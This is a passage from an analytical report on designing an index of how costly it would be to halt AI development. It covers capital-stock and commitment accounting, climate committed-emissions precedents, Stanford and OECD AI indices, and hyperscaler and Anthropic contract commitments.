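Publishing two sub-indices side by side, one for commitments and one for realised activity, avoids this. Between the earlier year and the later one, the commitments index falls from 90 to 30 and the activity index rises from 30 to 90. The drawback is that there is no headline number, and some readers will average the two themselves.

A designer could instead shift each series by its estimated lag before combining them. If contracts take two years to affect revenue, the index for 2028 would combine contracts from 2026 with revenue from 2028. This matches causes with their effects but loses the early warning, because contracts signed in 2028 would not count until 2030. The lag may also vary as much as it did for pig iron.

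A designer also cannot estimate the length of the lag from steady growth. If a series doubles every year, moving it back by two years is the same as dividing it by four, and once the designer has put it on a common scale, nobody can tell the shifted version from the original. Choosing the wrong lag can cause a large error. If the true lag is three years rather than two, the shifted series is twice as high as it should be.

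Converting flows into stocks is more promising. A flow is an amount per year, such as capital spending, while a stock is what exists at a given date. Statistical offices estimate a country's capital with the perpetual-inventory method:

K(t) = (1 − d)K(t − 1) + I(t)

K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is that year's investment, and d is the share of the old stock that wears out or becomes obsolete during the year. The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, for an industry that invests heavily for three years and then cuts back.

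| Year | Investment | Stock if d = 25% | Stock if d = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 115 | 125 |
| 2 | 60 | 146 | 166 |
| 3 | 80 | 190 | 221 |
| 4 | 20 | 162 | 208 |
| 5 | 20 | 142 | 197 |

In year 4 investment falls by 75%, but the stock falls by only 14% at the higher rate of depreciation. An index of investment alone would make entrenchment appear to have collapsed, although most of the data centres would still be there. A running total of investment would miss the decline and keep rising, to $320 billion in year 5. If investment stayed at $20 billion a year, the stock would shrink towards 20 / 0.25 = $80 billion.

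The weak point is the depreciation rate, d. With identical spending, the stock in year 5 is 39% larger at 15% depreciation than at 25%. The right rate for AI chips is disputed, so a designer should publish the result at several rates. Another weakness is that K measures what the assets cost, less depreciation, rather than what a halt would destroy.

Contracts can have a stock of their own, the backlog of signed commitments that companies have not yet carried out:

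B(t) = B(t − 1) + N(t) − I(t) − X(t)

N(t) is the value of new contracts and X(t) the value of cancelled ones. I(t) is investment made under earlier contracts, assuming for simplicity that companies sign a contract for everything they buy. If the backlog starts at $200 billion and companies sign $100 billion of new contracts, invest $60 billion under earlier ones and cancel $10 billion, the backlog ends at $230 billion. The $60 billion moves from the backlog to K, so it counts only once. An index that added new contracts to capital spending would count it twice, first when companies signed and again when they paid.

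The best design is probably a combination: two stocks, committed and realised, published side by side.

### Committed emissions, the closest precedent

Climate researchers have already built something like this. *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) estimates how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, vehicles and other equipment would emit over the rest of their lives if nobody built any more. The central estimate is 496 billion tonnes between 2010 and 2060 (range 282 to 701 billion), enough for a mean warming of 1.3 °C.

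*Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014) turned this into annual accounts for power stations. For a generator that will run for five years and emit one unit a year, ordinary accounts record one unit each year. Commitment accounts record all five units when the generator starts up, then subtract each unit as it is emitted. The method needs the year each generator started, its expected lifetime, its annual emissions and, if it has closed, the year it closed.

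Davis and Socolow also define a commitment ratio:

R = (new commitments + late closures − actual emissions − early closures) / actual emissions

Late closures are the extra commitments from plants that outlast their expected lives, and early closures are the commitments avoided when plants shut ahead of time. R is −1 if nobody builds new plants and all existing ones close on schedule, 0 if the remaining total is steady, and positive if it is growing. Around 2011, the world's new power plants added about 21 billion tonnes of commitments a year while existing ones emitted 12 billion, so R was about 0.8. For the invented AI backlog above, the equivalent is (100 − 60 − 10) / 60 = 0.5. This ratio would suit a reader who cares more about the direction of entrenchment than its level.

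The totals depend heavily on assumed lifetimes. Davis and Socolow put the remaining committed emissions from power plants in 2012 at 98 billion tonnes if plants last 20 years, 307 billion if they last 40, and 578 billion if they last 60. They stress that these emissions are not inevitable, since owners can close a plant early.

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) updated the count for all sectors to 2018 and estimated 658 billion tonnes, with a range of 226 to 1,479 billion depending on how long and how intensively people use the equipment. It reported another 188 billion from proposed power plants separately, which matters because a planned plant is cheaper to abandon than a finished one. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* found that cancelling coal projects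 before construction starts could by itself roughly close the coal sector's gap to countries' 2030 targets.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these commitments. Tong and colleagues compared their 658 billion tonnes with a remaining budget of 420 to 580 billion for limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and concluded that owners may have to retire some equipment early. But *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C* gives a 64% chance of staying below that limit if, from the end of 2018, owners phase out carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life.

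Deadlines based on commitments have also come with exceptions. The Oxford Martin School (2016) announced that, to keep an even chance of staying within 2 °C, the world could build no new emitting power plants after 2017 unless owners closed other plants early or fitted them with carbon capture. Pfeiffer, Hepburn and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Committed emissions from existing and planned power plants and asset stranding* that owners would have to abandon about 20% of global generating capacity to meet the Paris climate goals, even if they cancelled every planned plant. The size of a commitment showed how much governments would have to undo, but didn't predict whether they would.

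Much of this method would carry over to AI. A designer could keep a register of data centres with start dates and expected lifetimes, list unbuilt sites separately, remove cancelled projects and publish the total under several assumed lifetimes. Computing capacity would also be worth recording alongside money, because the sites most important for training frontier models may represent a modest share of AI investment. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial equipment accounted for more than 75% of committed emissions but less than 25% of the value of emitting equipment.

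The lifetimes would be harder to estimate. Davis and Socolow had records of 5,841 retired generators, whose median ages at closure were between 32 and 37 years depending on the fuel, but few large AI data centres have closed yet. Owners usually retire power plants because they are no longer profitable to run, rather than because the machinery has failed. AI chips will probably be retired for the same reason, so their lifetimes would depend on how fast better chips appear.

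A tonne of carbon dioxide is also a natural unit, and climate science supplies a budget to compare the total with. Entrenchment has neither.

The most important difference is that committed emissions measure what will happen if nobody intervenes, whereas entrenchment measures what it would cost to intervene. Suppose a data centre is expected to earn $2 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. The climate method would put its remaining commitment at $10 billion, but if half of that would come from existing models, a halt would destroy only $5 billion. An AI register would therefore need an extra column for the share of each asset's earnings that depends on newer models, which is the hardest column to fill in.

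### Commitments that outrun revenue

High commitments with low revenue can precede a steep rise in entrenchment or a steep fall, and the two cases look the same for a while. If revenue catches up, the industry gains customers, profits and political allies, but if it doesn't, companies cancel contracts, write off their data centres and lay off staff.

The cost of a halt depends heavily on whether demand arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies have committed $500 billion to new capacity. The capacity will be worth $650 billion if demand arrives and $100 billion if it doesn't. Under a halt it would be worth $80 billion either way. The halt would therefore cost 650 − 80 = $570 billion if demand arrives, but only 100 − 80 = $20 billion if it doesn't, because most of the money would have been lost anyway. The committed stock is $500 billion in both cases, while the expected cost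 of a halt at even odds is $295 billion.

Politicians may not see it this way. A government that imposed a halt a month before a crash would get the blame for the whole crash, and investors who still expected $650 billion would fight the halt as if they were certain to get it. After a crash, they would have less to defend, so a halt might be much easier to impose, although a government already rescuing lenders might be reluctant to risk another shock.

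Other data could help to tell the cases apart. Cancelled contracts, idle capacity and falling rental prices for chips would suggest a collapse, while customers paying in advance would suggest the opposite. A designer could also calculate how fast revenue must grow to cover promised payments. If revenue is R now and the payments due in year n are P, the required annual growth rate is (P / R)^(1/n) − 1. A company with revenue of $20 billion now and payments of $160 billion due in year 3 needs revenue growth of (160 / 20)^(1/3) − 1 = 100% a year, ignoring its other costs. If its revenue is growing by 150% a year, the commitments look like future entrenchment. If it is growing by 40%, the company will have to cut its plans or borrow. Borrowing can sustain the commitments for several more years, and each year of it adds to the lenders whom a halt would hurt.

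## What the Stanford and OECD indices measure

A designer who wants to publish both a committed stock and a realised one needs data series for each. Stanford University and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, run two of the best-known collections of AI data, and each has also built a composite index. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine projects of this kind, on subjects such as governments' readiness for AI and respect for democratic values. None of the nine measures how hard AI would be to stop, but some of their indicators may still be useful.

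### The Stanford report and its suppliers

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the ninth edition of a yearly reference book. It came out in April and mostly describes 2025. Its nine chapters run from research and development to public opinion. HAI publishes the data behind the charts but does not combine them into a total, so despite its name the report is not a composite index.

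Several figures in Stanford's AI Index are relevant to entrenchment. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, although HAI warns that the comparison probably understates China's spending because the state also invests through guidance funds. The power capacity of AI data centres rose to 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State draws at peak demand. The share of organisations using AI rose to 88%.

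HAI gets many of its numbers from other organisations, including Epoch AI (a research group that tracks models and computing power), the consultancy McKinsey, and the data companies Quid and Lightcast. An index designer can often go directly to these sources, which avoids waiting for HAI's next edition and makes it easier to see how they produced their numbers. This matters because, as HAI points out, organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data.

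Figures from the same report aren't always consistent. HAI puts "population-level adoption" of generative AI at nearly 53%, but also ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. If only 23 countries are above 28.3%, and adoption rises with national income, as HAI finds, the world as a whole can hardly be at 53%. The two numbers probably come from different measures of use. ITIF's *36.8 Percent of Individuals in OECD Countries Used Generative AI Tools* (2026), a note by an American think tank, reports a third figure, from an OECD database. An index that switched between these measures from one edition to the next would show a large rise or fall in use that never happened.

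### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's composite index, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, scores countries on the strength of their AI research, industry and institutions. The 2024 version compared 36 countries on 42 indicators for 2017 to 2023 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). It grouped the indicators into eight pillars: infrastructure, research, the economy, education, public opinion, government policy, diversity and responsible AI. A panel of experts weighted the pillars, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

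Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* explains that users can change those default weights, for any pillar or indicator, and see the resulting ranking. This feature would be worth copying in an entrenchment index, because a reader who thinks bank lending matters more than jobs could check whether the trend still holds under those weights. But it would also let a campaigner and a lobbyist each produce an official-looking number, so the designer would still have to defend one set of weights.

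The current version dates from November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and "streamlined" the set of indicators. Outside accounts disagree about how many indicators remain. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the Tool now scores countries on 23 indicators in seven pillars, while AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* still gives 42 in eight categories. Both could be right if the Tool displays all 42 but scores countries on only 23. The United States came first with 78.60, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59.

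### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD published its own composite on 19 February 2026. The OECD (2026) built it to track how well governments carry out the organisation's recommendation on AI, which member countries adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. Its 28 indicators fall under the recommendation's five policy areas:

- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI, meaning the data, computing and other resources that it needs
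- shaping rules and policies that enable AI and work across borders
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- co-operating internationally on trustworthy AI

Each area has sub-components, each with one or more indicators. An expert group met eight times over two years to work on the design. The OECD's technical paper covers the steps that any composite needs: making national data comparable, estimating missing values, putting the indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Its results for 2023 and 2024 differ widely between countries and between policy areas, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. The paper also includes sensitivity checks, which recalculate an index under other reasonable choices to see how much the results change.

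Imputation, the estimation of missing values, suits a comparison of countries fairly well. If Portugal has no figure for one year, its earlier figures or those of similar countries offer some guidance. Imputation would work less well for an entrenchment index, because many of the gaps would come from a handful of companies that have no close equivalent. The gaps also may not be random. A developer might stop publishing a number just when it becomes embarrassing, and an estimate based on earlier years would then hide the change that the index is meant to detect.

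The OECD does not intend its index as a ranking or as an absolute measure of what a country has done. It also advises caution in comparing one year with the next, since the indicators and data may change. For now the index covers only OECD members, which leaves out China, the most important partner in any joint halt, and Taiwan, where one company makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Why neither total measures entrenchment

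Both totals compare countries with one another, but measuring entrenchment requires comparing each year with earlier ones. The two comparisons can give very different results when a composite scales each indicator between the lowest and highest country in the same year, as many do. Suppose three countries have invested $10 billion, $40 billion and $110 billion in AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, they score 0, 30 and 100. If each country's investment doubles over the next year, the scores stay the same, although a halt would then put twice as much money at risk. Fixed end points, like those of the Human Development Index, would avoid this.

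A worse problem is that, in both indices, a country scores higher for things that make a halt easier as well as for things that make it harder. Campus Technology lists AI legislation among the Vibrancy Tool's indicators, alongside private investment and journal articles, and more of each counts in a country's favour. If Congress passed a law that let a regulator suspend training runs, the American score would tend to rise even though a halt had become easier. Among the OECD's five areas, money for research and computing makes a halt costlier, while effective rules and international co-operation make one easier to arrange, yet progress in any area raises the score. A designer could reverse the sign of some indicators, but would then have to decide the sign of every one, and for many, such as the number of AI papers, there is no good answer.

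The totals also arrive too late for a government that needs several years' warning, because publication can take up about two of those years. The Vibrancy Tool's data for 2024 appeared in November 2025, and Stanford HAI has promised the next update by the end of 2026. Just before that update, the newest score could describe a year that ended almost two years earlier. The OECD's first results also stop at 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that amounts to about 11-fold growth in two years (3.3² ≈ 10.9).

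### An index of how AI's supplies could fail

*Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) introduces the index most similar to an entrenchment index, the Artificial Intelligence Industrial Vulnerability Index. It covers the industry rather than countries, and measures how easily six developers of leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could lose something they need.

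It rests on an economic theory named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some products need every one of their inputs, so plenty of one can't make up for the absence of another. Pirrone and colleagues argue that advanced AI needs computing, energy, capital, talent and data in this way. They give each input a vulnerability Vᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight αᵢ, and combine them as follows:

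Index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

The weights add up to 1. If any input is completely vulnerable (Vᵢ = 1), the product is zero and the index is 1, however secure the other four are.

| Input | Weight | Vulnerability | A main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.40 | 0.85 | Taiwan has 92% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.90 | AI's energy use is growing faster than energy production |
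| Capital | 0.15 | 0.53 | Developers depend on money from a few cloud companies |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.54 | Five companies' labs write 72% of papers at top conferences |
| Data | 0.05 | 0.29 | Models are fairly reliable, and training is cheap relative to revenue |

The published result is 0.82, which Pirrone and colleagues call extreme. They randomly varied all 15 underlying figures by up to 20% up or down, and 95% of the results fell between 0.76 and 0.87. That range doesn't account for doubt about the weights, which matters much more than errors in the data. With equal weights, the index drops to 0.55. (The published scores for the five inputs give about 0.81 and 0.59 instead, so there seems to be an arithmetic error.) Pirrone and colleagues describe their weights as preliminary and recommend that a panel of experts review them.

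The energy score uses a ratio of growth rates that is capped at 1. AI's energy use was growing by 15% a year and the world's energy production by 4%, so the ratio of 3.75 was counted as 1. With this cap, a tiny industry growing by 5% a year would look as vulnerable as one that used half the world's electricity. Only a low-confidence figure for chip efficiency kept the energy score below 1. When Pirrone and colleagues left out that figure and another doubtful one, two of 15 in total, the energy score rose to 1 and raised the whole index to 1, the top of its scale. This is better evidence that the index is fragile than that their finding is stronger, which is what they conclude.

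Vulnerability can lower or raise entrenchment, depending on its source. An industry that relies on one chipmaker is easier for a government to halt than one that relies on fifty. The government needs to control only one essential input, so the O-ring formula is a reasonable starting point for measuring how enforceable a halt would be. But dependence on a few rich backers makes a halt harder. Microsoft had put $13.8 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic. These investments make the developers more vulnerable and also give two very powerful companies a reason to oppose a halt.

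The data collection method may be more useful than the total. Official statistics on the industry hardly exist, and Pirrone and colleagues note that the figures in Stanford's report are typically six to twelve months old when published. They therefore had a language model search for each figure and show its reasoning, then checked everything it returned against the original source. The work covered 66 sources and took about 40 hours, compared with an estimated 200 or more by hand. The checking was necessary because, in their trials, one model cited sources that didn't exist and another made calculation errors. A team could repeat the exercise every quarter, but so far the published index is a single snapshot from November 2025.

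### Which series are worth borrowing

The strongest candidates for measuring the realised stock are the power capacity of AI data centres and the amount of computing used to train new models. Both are measured in physical units, so inflation and share prices don't distort them, and Epoch AI tracks both. HAI's count of 5,427 American data centres is much less useful, because it gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus that draws a gigawatt.

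Private investment is a useful measure, but it covers money that investors put into AI companies and leaves out most of what a company like Amazon spends on data centres from its own cash. Estimates also vary widely. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, the OECD put AI's share of the world's venture capital at 61%, or $259 billion, which is less than HAI's figure for private investment in the United States alone. Another OECD paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), estimates public and private investment from national accounts, but only for countries in the European Union. The OECD has already had to correct its list of the leading investors, so a designer should keep every past version of a borrowed series to avoid mistaking a revision for a real change.

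Two of the vulnerability index's figures for capital come closer to measuring what a halt would destroy. The first divides developers' market value by their annual revenue, then divides the result by 80, the multiple that the internet company Yahoo! reached in 1999. The score of 0.52 implies that investors valued the developers at about 42 times their annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected a lot of growth. The second figure implies that annual spending on infrastructure was about 1.9 times revenue. Both figures depend on estimates and press reports because several of the companies were private at the time.

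If the index is meant to cover a halt by a single country, it also needs a measure of how close that country's rivals are. HAI found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March 2026, which suggests that the United States would soon lose its lead if it halted. This series may not last, however, because HAI also finds that the tests used to compare models are becoming too easy for them.

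Figures on use mostly belong in an index of withdrawal. The share of organisations that use AI, 88% in McKinsey's survey, can also rise by only another 12 points, however dependent those organisations become. HAI reports that the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is still below 10% in nearly all business functions, so that series could track change for longer.

One series in HAI's report estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, though they often pay nothing for it. Consumers would keep most of that value in a halt, because they would keep the models. But the value to the median user tripled in a year. If better models caused part of that increase, consumers would miss out on similar future gains in a halt, and this would be one of the few series to measure a loss directly. Some of the increase must also come from people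 learning to use the tools, which would continue during a halt, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

Polls and incident counts belong in the separate record of public concern. HAI counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD figure Cormann gives, which also includes hazards, averaged 324 a month in 2025, up from 92 in 2022. This is almost 3,900 a year, more than ten times HAI's count, because the OECD counts what the media report. Either series could show a trend, but the OECD's may rise partly because more journalists are writing about AI.

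| Series | Original source | Coverage | Frequency and delay | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data-centre capacity | Epoch AI | World | Yearly through Stanford HAI; sooner from Epoch AI | Realised stock |
| Private investment | Quid | Many countries, China understated | Yearly, in April for the previous year | Realised stock, as an annual flow |
| Public spending on AI | Government records, through Stanford HAI | United States and Europe | Yearly | Realised stock, if it separates defence |
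| Company value relative to revenue | Press and funding reports, through Pirrone and colleagues | Six developers | Once, November 2025 | Expected growth that a halt would end |
| Concentration of chipmaking | Industry analysts, through Pirrone and colleagues | World | Once, November 2025 | Separate measure of enforceability |
| Use by organisations | McKinsey | Surveyed companies | Yearly, in April for the previous year | Index of withdrawal |
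| Use by individuals | OECD database, through ITIF | OECD countries | Yearly, within about two months | Index of withdrawal |
| Incidents and hazards | Media reports, counted by the OECD | World | Monthly | Record of public concern |

An entrenchment index can leave out publications, patents and counts of AI laws. Although they are strong evidence of which country leads in research or regulation, they give very little information about what anyone would lose if AI were halted.

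None of the series in the table records contracts for unbuilt capacity. They could supply much of the data for the realised stock but none for the committed stock, so a designer has to get the data on commitments from the companies' own accounts.

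## Data on investment and contractual commitments

Listed American companies report their spending and many of their contracts every quarter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These reports can supply most of the data for a committed stock and much of the data for a realised one. The most important come from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. In autumn 2026, Anthropic also published its contracts in a prospectus for a public share offering.

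Headlines about "AI investment" can refer to any of five quantities. The table lists them in order, from money already spent to plans a company can drop without announcing it.

| Quantity | What it records | How a company gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money spent on servers, buildings and other long-lived assets | It can only resell the asset |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts to buy equipment, capacity or energy later | It pays, renegotiates or uses a right to terminate |
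| Leases not yet begun | Signed leases on sites or equipment that the owner hasn't handed over | Much the same as for a purchase commitment |
| Capex guidance | Management's forecast of the year's capex | It issues a new forecast |
| Announced plans | Targets in speeches and press releases | It stops mentioning them |

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, describes the announced Stargate plan as a $500 billion infrastructure project whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. An index that counted the $500 billion on the day of the announcement would record a jump in entrenchment before any servers had been ordered.

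### Capex in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
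| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion (the remainder) | – | over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |

The October guidance adds up to between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year. The four companies had already spent more than $515 billion of that by the end of September, so October guidance is much firmer than January guidance. For 2027 they have promised only that spending will rise, with phrases such as "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a total of a trillion dollars is likely.

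Guidance can also fall for reasons other than a loss of interest. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. An index that used guidance would count that delay as a small retreat from AI.

Capex is firmer, but it includes more than AI spending. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and the rest includes spending on warehouses. The quarterly figure also includes finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit, while Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. Comparing the two would therefore overstate how much of its annual budget Amazon had used.

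Some AI investment does not appear in tech companies' capex. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion and then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners will provide the other $33 billion, so an index based on Meta's capex would miss that money, even though the sites are for Meta's use.

### How long the assets last

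The realised stock depends on how quickly past investment loses its value. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of 7 to 40 years.

These asset lives imply a rate of depreciation. Suppose a company spends $65 on servers and $35 on buildings, and the buildings last 25 years on average. If it spreads each cost evenly over the asset's life, it writes off 65 / 6 + 35 / 25 = $12.2 in the first full year. If the servers last only three years, it writes off 65 / 3 + 35 / 25 = $23.1, almost twice as much. Because the six-year life is the owner's accounting estimate, the index should also publish versions of the stock that assume server lives of three and four years.

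Company profits are a poor guide to investment and commitments because depreciation begins only when an asset is ready for use. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article for the site Second Order by TKN, reports that Alphabet's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was $132.0 billion and its depreciation was $22.0 billion. Alphabet also had $145.3 billion of assets, mostly technical infrastructure, still under construction or assembly.

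### Why the commitments cannot be added

Three of the four companies published a total for purchase commitments on 30 September 2026. The headline figures add up to about $1.5 trillion, but Sean shows that each company follows its own rule.

| Company | Purchase commitments | What the figure counts | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $802.1 billion in deals with more than a year to run, at the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary, plus mainly open purchase orders | $130.5 billion |
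| Meta | $454.5 billion | Contracts that it cannot cancel, with variable deals at their minimum | $355.7 billion |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion | Agreements to acquire property and equipment, at the minimum price, without orders that it can generally cancel | $164.9 billion |
| Microsoft | No total | – | – |

Other sources support the two largest totals. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's management giving $924 billion, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure for Meta. An index designer should still collect every number from the filings themselves, along with the wording of the rule behind it.

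The rules can make identical companies look very different. Suppose a company has signed a contract to buy at least $10 billion of servers, and up to $30 billion if it needs more. It has also placed an ordinary $5 billion equipment order, which it can cancel. Under Alphabet's rule, the company would report $30 billion for the servers, and Alphabet's wider total would probably also include the $5 billion order. Under Meta's or Amazon's rule, it would report $10 billion.

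Even a single company can have several totals. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, which is probably the sum of $924 billion of purchases and the $152 billion that Alphabet reports for leases not yet begun and other obligations. A journalist could therefore correctly report that Alphabet has committed $802 billion, $924 billion or $1.08 trillion.

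Leaving out leases distorts the comparison further. Alphabet's purchase commitments are about twice as large as Meta's, but its total is only 30% larger when leases that have not yet begun are included, because Meta rents so many of its future sites.

The totals also include items that have little to do with frontier AI. Alphabet's includes content licences, and Meta's includes hardware for Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. Amazon has a separate line of $94.8 billion that combines energy with software and digital content. The totals also omit some contracts. For example, Meta gives no total for clean-energy contracts lasting up to 25 years, because they don't fix the amount of energy.

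A company with a low commitment figure may still plan to spend heavily. Amazon expects its 2027 capex to be well over the $220 billion of 2026, but its agreements to acquire property and equipment include only $63.9 billion for 2027. Less than 30% of the capex planned for 2027 is therefore under contract by Amazon's definition. In a halt, Amazon might be able to drop much of the rest at little cost.

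These figures are best used to compare each company with its own past. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's SEC filing, lists $237.7 billion of non-cancellable commitments and $182.9 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of March 2026. Six months later, both figures had almost doubled, while Meta's quarterly capex rose by 12% between the second quarter and the third. A designer could set each company's commitments to 100 at a starting date and track their growth, which works as long as the company keeps the same reporting rule. The index should leave Microsoft blank until the company publishes a figure, since a zero would be wrong.

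### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic's prospectus is the best available source for checking how much of a headline commitment is firm. The company amended it on 2 November 2026 to disclose $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The breakdown below is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

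| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stated total | $895.4 billion |
| Subject to conditions or to rights of termination | $213.8 billion |
| Firm remainder (895.4 − 213.8) | $681.6 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | about $447.5 billion |
| Due within 12 months of 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Conditional or terminable part of those 12 months | about $4.3 billion |
| Estimated payments under contracts without a fixed price, outside the total | $150–175 billion |

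About 76% of the total is firm. The rest depends on conditions such as suppliers raising the money, finding sites and getting regulatory approval. The commitment is $682 billion if an index counts only the firm part, and about $1.07 trillion if it counts everything Anthropic expects to pay.

Half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The firm amount due by the end of 2030 must be between $234 billion, if all of the conditional part comes due by then, and $443 billion, if none of it comes due between the end of the first 12 months and the end of 2030. An index should give less weight to distant payments because their present value is lower and there is far more time to renegotiate them. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $1 billion due in 2040 is worth about $340 million in 2026.

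Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), total compute commitments rose to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. If the conditional part stayed at $213.8 billion, the firm part rose to $687.1 billion.

An earlier draft shows how easily a change of scope can look like growth. In September, Reuters saw a confidential version with at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The 80% can be reconstructed from the contracts that KSL lists:

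| Supplier | Amount in the September draft | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can leave only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
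| AMD | over $20 billion | – |

The four firm contracts add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. The November total, published five weeks later, was 73% higher. Some of the increase was new business, since the minimum owed to Google had risen to $121.3 billion. But the November total also covers a longer period and a wider range of leases and suppliers. Combining the two totals in one series would therefore show a surge in commitments that mostly reflects the wider scope.

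### One contract in several accounts

A commitment by one company is usually part of another company's backlog, the value of signed contracts that a seller has yet to deliver. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's minimum payments at $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google. The three suppliers' combined backlogs are therefore at least $276.2 billion. To deliver the capacity, the suppliers have to order chips, buildings and power, so some of the same demand appears again in their own purchase commitments.

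Suppose a developer agrees to pay a cloud company $100 billion. The cloud company orders $60 billion of servers to do the work, and the server maker orders $30 billion of chips. The three purchase commitments add up to $190 billion. Adding the sellers' backlogs, which record the same contracts, brings the total to $380 billion, although the developer is paying only $100 billion. National accountants avoid this double counting by including only the value each company adds to its purchases, which here gives 40 + 30 + 30 = $100 billion.

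The same correction is hard to apply to AI because public sources rarely include both parties' records of a contract. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors looked for Anthropic's contracts in its suppliers' filings. The two largest, with Google and Amazon, appear only within broader totals. A smaller one is listed in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, as a cloud agreement worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

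Counting only developers' commitments would miss the capacity that hyperscalers buy for their own models, and counting only hyperscalers' commitments would miss the chips that Anthropic leases directly from Broadcom. Until someone can match the contracts, the safest course is to publish separate series for developers and hyperscalers and never add them together.

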